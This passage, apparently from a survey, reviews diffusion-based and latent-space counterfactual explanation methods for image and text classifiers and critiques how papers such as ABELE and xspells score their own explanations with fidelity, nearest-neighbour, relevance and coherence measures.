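Many later methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Training takes an image x₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The constant ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises to its maximum T, so x_T is practically pure noise. A neural network learns to predict the noise ε from x_t and t. To generate a new image, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise the network predicts. To edit an existing image, it adds noise only up to a step t below T, which preserves the broad layout, and then removes the noise while something else guides the result.

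In the method of Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, b's gradients do the steering. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. To turn a ladybird into a weevil, their method, DVCE, does the following:

1. Add noise to x up to step 100 of 200.
2. Predict the noise in the current image and subtract it. This gives an estimate of the clean image, which b needs because ordinary classifiers learn from images without noise.
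3. Calculate the label gradient, which points towards a higher probability of "weevil", and the distance gradient, which points away from x.
4. Scale both gradients to length 1 and combine them as 0.1 × label gradient − 0.15 × distance gradient.
5. Remove a little noise, shift the result in the combined direction, and repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

Because step 4 fixes the lengths, the same settings work for different images and classifiers. But the procedure works only if b is adversarially robust, meaning it was trained to resist adversarial examples. With an ordinary classifier, DVCE produced tiny changes without visible meaning, much like adversarial examples, even though its generator makes realistic images.

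Augustin and colleagues' solution is to bring in another classifier r, which is robust. They replace b's label gradient with r's, but if r's gradient points more than 30° away from b's, they first rotate it until the angle is exactly 30°. Scaled to length 1, the rotated gradient is

cos 30° · v + sin 30° · u ≈ 0.87 · v + 0.5 · u,

where v is the direction of b's gradient and u is the direction of the part of r's gradient at right angles to it. A small enough step this way still raises b's probability for the target label. However, b's gradient hardly changed the picture on its own, so most of what a viewer sees probably comes from r and the diffusion model.

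This affects the conclusions about b. Augustin and colleagues explained three ordinary classifiers and found that the edits for "church" and "stupa" changed mainly roofs and towers in each case. They suggest these are the most prominent features for all three. But r contributed to every edit, which could also account for the agreement.

In the numerical comparison with other methods, DVCE explains a robust classifier without using r, so the results don't show how well it explains ordinary classifiers. DVCE's edits reached an average probability of 0.932 for the target label. A method that changes pixels directly reached 0.945 with less than half the total pixel change, but its images were less realistic by the usual measure.

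### TIME

TIME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, needs only b's labels and a collection of images like those b learned from. It builds on Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text descriptions. Stable Diffusion represents words as vectors, and TIME learns vectors for invented words while leaving the rest of the model unchanged:

1. Learn a context word from all training images, using the phrase "A [context] picture". For a collection of portraits, it stands for what the portraits have in common.
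2. Query b on the training images. For each label, learn a class word from the images to which b gives that label, using the phrase "A [context] image with a [class]".
3. Run the diffusion process backwards on x, with the phrase for its current label, to find the noise from which Stable Diffusion would recreate x. Stop after 25 to 35 of 50 steps.
4. Remove the noise again, this time with the phrase for the target label.
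5. Query b on the result. If the label has not changed, try again with more steps or stronger guidance.

Guidance is the extra weight given to the phrases. Let ε_target and ε_source be the noise that Stable Diffusion predicts with the target phrase and with the original phrase. TIME removes

(1 + w) · ε_target − w · ε_source,

which pushes the image towards the target and away from its current class. On 1,000 portraits, this changed 92.9 per cent of b's labels about smiling, compared with 75.9 per cent for ordinary guidance, which subtracts the prediction without any phrase.

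More steps and a larger w change more labels but also more of the face. With 25 steps and w = 3, TIME flipped 30.1 per cent of the labels, and the average similarity to the original face was 0.90. With 35 steps and w = 5, it flipped 95.0 per cent, but the similarity fell to 0.63. TIME therefore starts with low settings and increases them only when an edit fails.

TIME works less well on street scenes, where the classifier b decides whether a car should stop or move forward. It flipped 81.8 per cent of the labels but changed most of each image. Jeanneret and colleagues conclude that scenes with several relevant objects need specialised methods.

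### Scores for edited images

Papers on images report the flip rate, as papers on text do, and add measures of realism, identity preservation and sparsity.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism. An image-recognition network turns every real and every edited image into a vector of features. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance matrix of the real images' features, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the edited images, then

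FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². A low FID means that the two sets have similar features overall, but it does not show that any particular image looks real.

For portraits, a face-recognition network measures how well the edit preserves identity by scoring the similarity between each original face and its edited version. Face verification accuracy is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.5, and face similarity is the average score. The usual measure of sparsity is the mean number of attributes changed. Another network checks attributes such as age and smiling before and after the edit.

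Leaving most pixels unchanged improves the FID. ACE, an earlier method by Jeanneret and colleagues, starts from an adversarial change, uses a diffusion model to make it meaningful, and then restores most of the original pixels. Its FID for smiles is 3.21 with the restoration and 26.1 without it, while TIME's is 10.98. A variant of the FID, sFID, reduces this effect by comparing the edited versions of one half of the images with the originals of the other half.

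People's ratings of realism may also differ from the FID. In a study by Augustin and colleagues, 20 participants judged 52.2 per cent of the images from Blended Diffusion, an adapted editing method, to be realistic, compared with 34.7 per cent for DVCE. Yet DVCE had the better FID, at 17.6 against 27.9. Augustin and colleagues explain that participants could call an image realistic even if it did not show the target class.

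Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, compiled results for CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, where each edit has to change b's label for smiling:

| Method | Generator | FID | sFID | Face verification | Face similarity | Attributes changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiVE | Variational autoencoder | 107.0 | – | 35.7% | – | 7.41 | – |
| STEEX | GAN | 21.9 | – | 97.6% | – | 5.27 | – |
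| DiME | Diffusion | 18.1 | 27.7 | 96.7% | 0.67 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE | Diffusion | 3.21 | 20.2 | 100.0% | 0.89 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| TIME | Diffusion with text | 10.98 | 23.8 | 96.6% | 0.79 | 2.97 | 97.1% |
| RCSB | Diffusion | 3.04 | 20.0 | 100.0% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | Diffusion | 2.51 | 18.1 | 100.0% | 0.94 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | One-step noise removal | 1.98 | 17.9 | 100.0% | 0.93 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

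TIME flips about as many labels as DiME and ACE, even though those methods use b's gradients. It compares less well with them when the edit has to change a person's apparent age. In that case it flips 89.9 per cent of the labels, and only 79.3 per cent of the edited faces pass as the same person.

The newest methods mainly give better control over where the image is edited. RCSB restricts the edit to selected regions, while *MaskDiME* (2026) uses b's gradients to reselect the region during the edit. FiRe, by a largely overlapping team, mixes x with a fixed amount of noise and adjusts the noisy image up to 15 times. After each adjustment, a network predicts the clean image in a single step. To edit smiles in a lower-resolution version of the portraits, FiRe selects the 5 per cent of pixels with the largest gradients, keeps the largest connected patch, and adds a small margin. Pixels outside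 this area are copied from the original, which contributes to the low FID.

FiRe stops when b gives the target label a probability of at least 0.85. Without this rule, the FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and the number of changed attributes from 1.22 to 1.42. With two labels, the decision already changes at 0.5, so FiRe's edits may still go further than necessary, although Zeng and colleagues describe the result as the earliest sufficient edit.

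*DocVCE* (2025) applies gradient-guided diffusion to scanned documents and then refines the edit patch by patch. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets users switch named concepts on and off while the image forms. It reports flip rates on CelebA at least as high as those of methods that need a separate classifier for noisy images. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a flow model, a relative of diffusion models, in latent space and aims to preserve the regions that should not change.

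### Naming the change in words

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) presents DeX, a method that explains, without drawing an edited image, why a classifier labels a photograph private rather than public. DeX relies on OmniBind, a model that gives images and texts vectors in the same space, so that a photograph of a wedding lies close to the word "wedding".

One language model describes the photograph, and another extracts tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX tries every combination of up to three tags, which makes 63 combinations for seven tags. For each one, it calculates a direction e by subtracting the vector of a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", from the vector of a phrase that names the tags. It scales e to length 1 and subtracts it from the image's vector x:

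x̂ = x − e.

If b labels x̂ public, the tags count as an explanation. One explanation for a driving licence is "license, woman, issuing agency". DeX keeps the successful combinations that no other beats on both closeness to x and b's confidence in the new label. It then shows the three that differ most from each other.

Baia and Cavallaro evaluate the explanations on two collections of photographs and compare DeX with CounTEX, which uses a fixed list of concepts:

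- Proximity is the average cosine similarity between x and x̂. DeX scores about 0.64 and CounTEX between 0.54 and 0.57.
- Diversity is the average of 1 minus the cosine similarity between explanations of the same image. DeX scores 0.29 on PrivacyAlert and 0.22 on VISPR. CounTEX gives only one explanation per image.
- Groundedness is the share of tags that a separate image-tagging model also finds in the photograph. DeX scores 75 to 77 per cent. CounTEX's top three concepts score 35 per cent on PrivacyAlert and 15 per cent on VISPR.

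DeX found an explanation for 99.4 per cent of the correctly classified private images in PrivacyAlert and 92 per cent in VISPR. CounTEX can reach 100 per cent, but often changes more than 50 concepts to do so. As a check, Baia and Cavallaro added random noise to the image vectors. With 200 attempts per image, noise alone flipped the label for 22 per cent of PrivacyAlert images and 46 per cent of VISPR images. When they required a confidence of at least 0.7 in the new label, the shares fell to 3 and 26 per cent. Some of DeX's successes on VISPR may therefore have little to do with the concepts it names.

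The classifier in these experiments is linear, so its score is s = a·x + c, with weights a and constant c. Subtracting a concept's vector e from x changes the score by −a·e. Removing "woman" therefore changes the score of every image by the same amount, including images without a woman. For a given concept, whether the label flips depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary, not on whether the concept is present, so groundedness is essential.

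DeX also inherits errors from the language models. One description mentioned six people around a table, but the extracted tags included the chairs and cups and left out the people. If b labelled that photograph private because of the people, DeX's explanation could not show this. DeX also cannot explain a classifier that takes only pixels as input, because such a classifier cannot take the vector x̂.

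### Does the edit show the classifier or the generator?

A portrait generator adding a smile may raise the corners of the mouth, show the teeth and narrow the eyes, because these usually occur together in photographs. The classifier b may respond only to the teeth. The edit flips the label and looks natural, but a reader would wrongly conclude that b also uses the eyes. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises the related concern that an encoder from outside the classifier can introduce its own bias.

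*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) unintentionally provides evidence for this objection. Its method edits medical images without consulting any classifier. It splits each image's latent vector into a part that healthy and diseased images share and a part specific to one group, then swaps the specific parts. A classifier that He and Gori trained separately on real images gave the intended label to 91.4 per cent of the edited brain scans, 98.1 per cent of the edited blood cell images and 86.3 per cent of the edited retinal scans showing one of two diseases.

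A high flip rate is therefore possible without any information about b. He and Gori see their method's independence as an advantage because it makes the edits less sensitive to a classifier's biases. But a developer who wants to find those biases needs edits that are sensitive to them.

TIME is only partly better off, because b influences its edits through the labels of the training images and the decision to try again. If one classifier recognised smiles by the teeth and another by the cheeks, but both labelled every training image alike, TIME would learn the same class words for both, apart from random variation. One of its street-scene edits removed the red lights and added motion blur, which changed the label from "stop" to "forward". Cars that may drive on are usually moving, so the class word for "forward" could include blur even if b ignores it. Querying b on a version with only the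 blur added would test whether b responds to blur alone.

One reply, which also applies to Polyjuice's edits to texts, is that a changed label is a fact about b, whatever produced the edit. But the changed label doesn't show which part of the edit matters, and edits to images often change several things at once.

Augustin and colleagues respond by keeping class information out of the generator. Their diffusion model was trained on images without labels, so it receives no zebra label when b's gradients push the image toward a zebra. But it has learned which features occur together, so once the gradients have produced a few stripes, it may add the rest of the animal. When the method explains an ordinary classifier, it also uses the robust classifier r, which brings class information back in.

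StylEx handles this better because it changes one attribute at a time and measures the effect on b. If larger pupils lower the probability of "cat" and an open mouth does not, a reader learns which of the two matters. This works only to the extent that each latent number controls a single attribute. MaskDiME and FiRe also reduce the problem by confining the edit to areas with large gradients, but the generator still determines what appears there.

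*GRAIL* (2026), which explains classifiers of time series, warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness of explanations while making that measure less meaningful. The paper therefore tests the generator directly by checking how often real values fall within the ranges the generator predicts. The predictions were poorly calibrated on the kinds of data where the explanations scored as most faithful.

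A developer can undo the changes one region at a time and query b after each step, as with MiCE's edits, but this tests only what the generator changed. Checking whether the generator missed a feature that b relies on requires knowing in advance which features b uses, which is possible with synthetic images whose factors are known.

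## The scores that the methods report for themselves

The ABELE and xspells papers could not test whether an explanation pointed to the features the classifier relied on, because those features were unknown. They measured other properties, such as how well the decision tree copies the black box b and how much an explanation changes when the input x changes slightly. They report good results on nearly all of these measures, but wrong or empty explanations would also score well on several of them.

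### Fidelity

Fidelity is the share of neighbours to which the surrogate gives the same label as b. Let H be the neighbourhood of x, consisting of N latent vectors h, and let c be the decision tree. Then

fidelity = (1/N) · Σ 1[c(h) = b(dec(h))], summed over all h in H.

Both teams compare their own fidelity with that of LIME, whose surrogate is a linear model.

Guidotti and colleagues report that ABELE had higher fidelity than LIME on all three image collections when the classifier b was a random forest. When b was a neural network, LIME's average fidelity was slightly higher, though ABELE's fidelity varied much less from image to image. They conclude from the statistical significance of the differences that ABELE's surrogate is more faithful, but their averages for neural networks contradict this.

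The gap reported for xspells is far larger. The scores are averages over about 100 texts from each collection. BVAE is the autoencoder that was trained on the explained texts, and OVAE is the one based on Optimus.

| Collection | Forest: BVAE | Forest: OVAE | Forest: LIME | Network: BVAE | Network: OVAE | Network: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
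| Film reviews | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| YouTube comments | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| Political statements | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Questions | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.37 |

Seven of LIME's ten averages are below 0.5, which is suspiciously low for a rate of agreement with b. There are only two labels, so a surrogate that always gave the more common label in the neighbourhood would agree with b at least half the time. LIME's software reports R², the share of the variation in b's output that the linear model accounts for, and 0.21 would be an ordinary value for R². If the LIME columns contain R², the table compares two different quantities.

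The xspells figures are high largely because its developers measured fidelity on the same neighbourhood to which they had fitted the tree. This is common practice, and *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) defines the fidelity of a surrogate in the same way. But the tree had the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library, and with these a tree keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single label. Since xspells removes duplicate vectors, such a tree can reproduce the label of every neighbour, even if b's labels are decided by coin tosses. On 200 new neighbours labelled by coin tosses, the same tree would agree with b about half the time. The reported values are slightly below 1, so some detail of the experiment probably differed from the published description, but they still don't measure how well the tree predicts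 b's labels for neighbours it has not seen.

Each method also gets its score on neighbours of its own making. Suppose that method A generates 200 neighbours for a review, of which b labels 190 negative and 10 positive, and its surrogate always answers "negative". Method B generates 100 neighbours of each label, and its surrogate gets 85 per cent of each group right. If these success rates carry over to the other method's neighbours, the scores are:

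| Surrogate | On A's neighbours | On B's neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A (always "negative") | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| B (right on 85% of each label) | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A's surrogate does not distinguish negative from positive reviews, but A looks better on the diagonal values, 0.95 and 0.85, which are the only ones that papers report. xspells limits this effect by using SMOTE when the rarer label makes up less than 40 per cent of the neighbourhood, so a constant answer would score at most 0.6. The runs with Optimus did not use SMOTE, so a high fidelity there could come partly from unbalanced neighbourhoods.

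A fair comparison would run both surrogates on the same texts, which neither team did. It is possible because a program can convert any text into either the latent vectors that the tree takes or the words that LIME's model takes.

Fidelity can also stay high when the autoencoder is poor. On hate speech, OVAE reproduced the tweets far worse than BVAE, but fidelity fell only from 0.98 to 0.97. The tree can copy b well even on texts that have nothing to do with x. Readers also see only the exemplars and counter-exemplars, not the tree. In xspells, b itself labels these examples, so the labels would be correct even if the tree were bad.

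### A nearest-neighbour classifier in place of a reader

Both teams tested their explanations with a one-nearest-neighbour classifier (1-NN) instead of people. A 1-NN gives an input the label of the most similar example it has, and good examples should enable even this simple program to assign the right labels. Kim and colleagues had used a similar test for prototypes, but ABELE's and xspells' versions measure different things.

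In ABELE's version, Guidotti and colleagues generated n exemplars and counter-exemplars, and the 1-NN used them to classify unseen images. They did the same with n prototypes and criticisms from MMD-critic, and with n images from k-medoids. Overall, the 1-NN was about equally accurate with all three methods. ABELE did best with up to four examples and MMD-critic with more. Guidotti and colleagues remark that additional examples from ABELE confuse the 1-NN.

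They describe this as recognising the real label of an image, so the test concerns how well a few pictures represent the ten kinds of digit or clothing. It doesn't require any connection with b, and k-medoids, which never uses b, had comparable accuracy. When b is accurate, its labels nearly match the real ones, so the difference between predicting b's labels and predicting the real ones is easy to overlook. The neural network for MNIST was right on 99.2 per cent of the test images, but the random forest for CIFAR-10 was right on only 46.1 per cent. Examples that led the 1-NN to copy this forest perfectly would therefore score 46.1 per cent, and examples that ignored the forest could score higher.

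The test for xspells uses a separate 1-NN for each explained text x. Each 1-NN used n exemplars and n counter-exemplars picked at random from the explanation, and the test checked whether it gave x the label b(x). The baseline used n randomly chosen training texts for each label. xspells was clearly more accurate than this baseline, especially for small n, and one or two examples of each kind were enough.

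Here the right answer does come from b, but the reader already knows it, because an explanation begins with the label that b gave x and the exemplars carry the same label by definition. A method could get a perfect score by returning x as its own exemplar and any differently labelled text as the counter-exemplar, since the 1-NN would find x at distance 0 and give the correct label every time. A reader would learn nothing from this explanation, and it would do badly on ABELE's version of the test, where the examples have to classify other inputs. A high score on one version is therefore no reason to expect a high score on the other.

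The baseline is also weak, because random training texts have no particular relation to x. Beating them shows only that the examples resemble x more than arbitrary reviews do. A stronger baseline would be the real texts closest to x with each label.

Even the resemblance may be superficial, because the 1-NN compares texts by their TF-IDF vectors, that is, by shared words. For the run with Optimus, the developers print five example sentences to explain the neural network's label for "You can practically hear george orwell turning over", but only two share any word with the review. An exemplar about tasting cherries contains "you" and "can", and a counter-exemplar about patience contains "you". With equal word weights, the 1-NN would choose the exemplar and get b's label right because of two words unrelated to films. If no example shares a word with x, all distances are equal and the answer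 depends on how the program breaks ties.

The xspells developers describe the 1-NN as an approximation of a human judge. They also write that a study with people is still needed, and that automatic measures are known to agree only moderately with human judgements.

### Relevance

ABELE's third measure evaluates its saliency map. If the map really marks the parts of an image that matter, covering the other parts should not change b's label. Guidotti and colleagues cover every pixel whose value in the map is below the τ-th percentile, so τ = 70 covers about 70 per cent of the pixels. Relevance is the share of images that keep their label:

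relevance(τ) = (1/N) · Σ 1[b(masked x) = b(x)].

On CIFAR-10, ABELE resisted masking better than all six methods it was compared with, whether the covered pixels turned black, grey or white. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the result depended on the colour of the mask. ABELE was among the best with grey and white, but with black it was about average on Fashion-MNIST and, in the paper's words, "not good for mnist".

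The images in both collections have black backgrounds. A black mask erases parts of the digit but leaves the empty background unchanged, so the result still looks like handwriting with some strokes missing. Grey and white masks also cover the background, which produces images unlike any digit in the collection. Guidotti and colleagues criticise LIME for using such unnatural images, but their own test relies on them too. On digits, ABELE comes out worst with the black mask, the only one that keeps the images fairly natural.

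A deeper problem is the order in which pixels are masked. ABELE's map contains the median difference between x and its exemplars, which can be positive or negative. For example, five pixels might have the values −80, −5, 0, 5 and 120. At the first pixel, the exemplars have ink and x does not. At the last, x has ink and the exemplars do not. x and the exemplars agree on the other three. According to the paper, pixels on which they agree must stay as they are, while the first and last may change. Masking at τ = 80 covers the first four pixels, including all three that must stay, and leaves only the last, which may change. Unless the developers transformed the map before using it, a good score contradicts their reading of the map.

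Tied values distort the comparison with other methods because they make the test easier for maps that have many of them. Gradient × input, for example, multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so if black has the value 0, the black background of a digit gets exactly 0. The percentile threshold is then often 0 as well, and since the rule covers only pixels below the threshold, it covers far fewer than τ per cent of them.

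Some classifiers would also produce a high relevance for any map. If b labels nearly every heavily masked image "eight", images of eights keep their label no matter which pixels the mask covers. A comparison with randomly chosen pixels would reveal this.

Bodria and colleagues describe the reverse procedure, deletion, which removes the most important pixels or words first and should make b's confidence in its label drop sharply. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds them back. For explanations that consist of weights, a related measure called faithfulness calculates the correlation between each feature's weight and the damage done by removing that feature. All these procedures require a score for every pixel or word, so they can evaluate ABELE's map but not its exemplars and counter-exemplars, which have no scores of this kind.

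### Coherence and stability

An explanation that changes completely when x hardly changes is difficult to trust. Guidotti and colleagues measure this with a Lipschitz ratio, which divides the change in the saliency map by the change in the image. If s is the map for x and sᵢ the map for a nearby image xᵢ, then

robustness(x) = max ‖sᵢ − s‖ / ‖xᵢ − x‖,

where the maximum covers all xᵢ within a distance ε of x. They set ε to 0.1. For coherence, the nearby images are real ones with the same label from b. For stability, they are images to which the team added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. Lower values are better.

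The table gives the averages for neural networks. Saliency uses plain gradients. Integrated gradients averages gradients over a series of images from a reference image to x. ε-LRP passes the network's score backwards through its layers, and occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the output changes.

| Method | Coherence, CIFAR-10 | Coherence, Fashion-MNIST | Coherence, MNIST | Stability, CIFAR-10 | Stability, Fashion-MNIST | Stability, MNIST |
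|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABELE | 0.575 | 0.451 | 0.380 | 0.575 | 0.455 | 0.380 |
| Saliency | 0.471 | 0.413 | 0.391 | 0.468 | 0.415 | 0.393 |
| Gradient × input | 0.542 | 0.492 | 0.740 | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.729 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.532 | 0.561 | 0.789 | 0.561 | 0.554 | 0.776 |
| ε-LRP | 0.542 | 0.492 | 0.740 | 0.518 | 0.490 | 0.729 |
| Occlusion | 1.08 | 0.904 | 0.734 | 0.957 | 0.908 | 0.726 |
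| LIME | 1.919 | 1.618 | 1.475 | 1.898 | 1.616 | 1.485 |

According to the paper's abstract, ABELE outperforms existing explainers in coherence and stability. In the paper's table, however, saliency, the oldest and simplest gradient method, scores better than ABELE on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. ABELE leads only on MNIST, by about 0.01, which is less than the standard deviation of either method, and it comes fifth of seven on CIFAR-10. The body of the paper calls ABELE only comparable to the best methods, but it names gradient × input and integrated gradients as the best, which doesn't match the table either.

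For random forests, the paper compares only ABELE and LIME, and ABELE's scores were consistently much better. Its coherence was between 0.57 and 0.82, compared with 1.69 to 2.59 for LIME. Its stability was between 0.37 and 0.52, while LIME's was about 1.46 throughout.

The result may still depend partly on the scale of the maps. Halving every value in a map halves the ratio without changing what the map shows, so the comparison makes sense only if all maps have the same scale. The paper does not mention a common scale. It is also unclear how distances between images were scaled. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves an image by a distance of 1, ten times the limit ε. Hardly any noisy copies or pairs of real photographs or digits would be that close together, so Guidotti and colleagues must have measured distances in some other way.

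On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, each method's coherence score is also within 2 per cent of its stability score. This is surprising, because the coherence test compares different real images and the stability test adds noise to them. It would be less surprising if the ratios mostly reflected the typical size of each method's map.

Guidotti and colleagues attribute ABELE's stability to its autoencoder, which tends to remove noise, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. The map is x minus the median of the exemplars. If the autoencoder removes the noise completely, the exemplars stay the same and the map changes by exactly the noise added to x, so the ratio of the map's change to the input's change is 1. The reported ratio for noisy digits is 0.38, so either the exemplars changed somewhat with the noise or the team rescaled the maps.

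A method can also get a low ratio without explaining anything. One that returns the same map for every image has a ratio of 0, the best possible value. Correct explanations can also have a high ratio. If b recognises one nine by its closed loop and a similar nine by its stem, the two explanations should differ.

For xspells, the developers devised a separate index. Let x_c be the text closest to x among those they explained, and x_f the tenth closest. The index divides the rate at which the explanation changes towards x_f by the rate at which it changes towards x_c:

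C(x) = [dist_e(x_f, x) / dist(x_f, x)] / [dist_e(x_c, x) / dist(x_c, x)].

Here dist is the cosine distance between TF-IDF vectors. The other distance, dist_e, compares the ten frequent words in each explanation. It is 0 if the two lists are the same and 1 if they share no words. The best value of C is 1. xspells averaged between 1.09 and 1.33, depending on the collection, classifier and autoencoder, and LIME between 1.05 and 1.17. xspells was therefore slightly less coherent, and the difference was statistically significant in most cases. The developers regard this as a trade-off for more varied examples.

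However, the index treats completely unrelated explanations as coherent. Suppose x_c is at a distance of 0.80 from x and x_f is at 0.86, and a program explains every text with ten random words that never recur. Both values of dist_e are then 1, and C = (1/0.86) / (1/0.80) = 0.93, which is closer to 1 than any of xspells' averages. If x and x_c get identical word lists, which ought to count as perfect coherence, calculating the index requires dividing by zero.

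The comparison with LIME is also uneven, because LIME's ten words come from x. The questions in one collection have fewer than nine words on average, so for many of them LIME's list is the whole question. For those questions, the index measures how much their words overlap, regardless of the weights LIME gave them.

Neither team measured how much the examples change when the same method explains the same input twice.

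### Diversity

The 2022 version of xspells also scores how varied its counter-exemplars are, using the objective g(S) itself. The developers compared the sets found by the greedy algorithm with sets of the closest counter-exemplars, and the greedy sets had significantly higher values of g. They expected this because the greedy algorithm searches for sets with a high g, and they present the experiment as a way to see how large the gain is. They add that the choice between the two strategies made little difference to usefulness and coherence. A test of diversity would need a measure that neither strategy optimises, such as the number of different ways to obtain the other label that readers can find in the examples.

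### Counterfactual methods in general

Such evaluations are common. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 counterfactual methods and identified five deficits in how researchers evaluate them.

They consider the neglect of users the most serious deficit. Of 117 papers, 36 report a study with people. Many of these studies examine counterfactual explanations in general, and only 25 test the method that the paper introduces. (The abstract gives the share of methods tested as 21 per cent, but this is 25 divided by the 117 papers, not by the 100 methods.) Only 7 papers compare methods in a user study.

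The next two deficits are the lack of agreed standards for plausibility and sparsity. Nearly all researchers claim that their methods produce plausible counterfactuals, but some take this to mean closeness to x, others changes to sensible features, and others resemblance to the data. Keane and colleagues point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with two rooms but makes no sense. Researchers agree that a counterfactual should be sparse, meaning that it changes few features, but some ask for one or two changes and others accept between 8 and 30.

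The fourth deficit is the lack of figures for coverage, the share of inputs for which a method produces a good counterfactual. Coverage is reported for only 22 per cent of the methods, and its definition varies. The fifth is the lack of comparisons. Forty of the 100 method papers contain a comparative test, and some of those compare only variants of the paper's own method.

ABELE and xspells do better than average on the last point, since both papers compare against other methods. But they compare mainly against LIME, which returns weights, and neither paper compares its counter-exemplars with those of another method that generates them. Neither reports coverage or the distance between x and its counter-exemplars, although both methods are described as finding examples close to x.

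Keane and colleagues propose four standard measures for future work:

- Proximity is the average distance between x and its counterfactual, by two common formulas.
- Sparsity is the number of changed features, broken down from one to five.
- Coverage is the share of inputs with a good counterfactual, which could for now mean one with at most three changes. A second figure would count counterfactuals that do not resemble the data.
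- Relative distance divides the average distance of the generated counterfactuals by that of the closest real items with another label.

An example from the same paper shows why none of these scores is enough alone. For one recording of brain activity, the closest real recording with another label was 38.29 away. An artificial counterfactual was 3.88 away, which gives it an excellent relative distance of 0.10, but it gets that close through a sudden spike that does not occur in real recordings.

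The measures are hard to apply to images and text. If a nine is redrawn with slightly more slant, dozens of pixels change, but a reader sees one difference. Keane and colleagues acknowledge that a feature of an image may have to be a patch or something more abstract. For text, xspells would score very badly on a count of changed words.

Keane and colleagues also want studies with people to decide which measures to adopt. This is right for measures of comprehensibility, but such studies would not settle whether an explanation is correct, because people can accept a wrong one. They cite a finding that people trust a model more when its explanations leave out sensitive features such as race and gender. A measure based on what people accept would give higher scores to explanations with such omissions. Their proposal explicitly leaves aside how faithful an explanation is to the classifier.

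### Surveys and benchmarks

Bodria and colleagues compare explanation methods for tables, images and text, and sort them by type of explanation. Prototypes and counterfactuals are among the types they list for all three kinds of data. One of their counterfactuals changes "The movie is not that bad", labelled positive, to "The movie is that bad", labelled negative. They also measure and compare the faithfulness, stability, robustness and running time of some of the methods.

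The measures they define suit some explanations much better than others. Fidelity requires a surrogate, and deletion, insertion and faithfulness require weights. Stability is again a Lipschitz ratio, so it requires explanations that can be subtracted from each other. The definitions don't specify how to score a set of example images or sentences, or how to subtract one set from another. ABELE can receive a fidelity score through its tree and a stability score through its map, but neither score applies to its exemplars, which are left to visual inspection.

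Their examples also show why inspecting an explanation is not enough to judge it. The classifier being explained predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Anchor, a method that searches for conditions sufficient to fix the label, gave prominence to the person's family relationship. LORE, from which ABELE and xspells descend, used education, occupation and capital gains, and left the relationship out. For one person, two procedures in the same software package disagreed about whether sex had raised or lowered the prediction. Each explanation seems reasonable, and nobody can say which is right without independent knowledge of what the classifier uses.

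*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026), a software library and benchmark, is the most recent attempt at a common standard. It tests 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, with the same preprocessing, data splits and classifiers for every method. This removes the main defect of the fidelity comparisons above, in which each method supplied its own test data. Thirteen of the datasets are for assigning labels and five are for predicting a number. The classifiers are logistic regression and a small neural network.

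The benchmark measures validity (another name for the flip rate), distance from x, the share of features changed, and plausibility. Furman and colleagues measure plausibility with a model trained to estimate how probable a counterfactual is, given the data. No method does best on every measure. CCHVAE, which is the closest in design to xspells because it searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, flips nearly every label and produces plausible results. CADEX stays closest to x, but its results are less plausible. DiCE changes the fewest features. Methods that look for a single rule for everyone can fail badly. One of them, AReS, succeeded for only 17 per cent of the people in the census data.

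CEL uses only tabular data. It includes no text, and it treats its only image dataset, 1,797 handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels, as 64 columns of numbers. It also reduces tasks with several labels to a choice between two. Its 14 methods don't include ABELE, xspells or LORE. CEval compares several text-rewriting methods on a common basis, but it doesn't include a method that generates separate example sentences either.

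CEL's scores also aren't compared with a known right answer, although one could have been calculated for the logistic regression. For a logistic regression with score s and coefficients θ, the closest counterfactual lies at a distance of |s| / ‖θ‖ from x, provided that all features are numeric and can change freely. With θ = (3, 4) and s = −2, this distance is 2/5 = 0.4, so a method that returns a counterfactual at a distance of 0.6 has gone 50 per cent too far. The benchmark averages each method's distances over both classifiers and doesn't report the minimum distance needed.

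Extending CEL to images and text would require work on its measures as well as new datasets. Its sparsity measure counts changed columns, so it would penalise ABELE for making a digit lean, which changes many pixels. Its plausibility estimate would have to work on far larger inputs: the widest table in the benchmark has 64 columns, whereas xspells represents one film review with 259,063 numbers. Furman and colleagues leave more complex kinds of data to future work.

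## Tests with people

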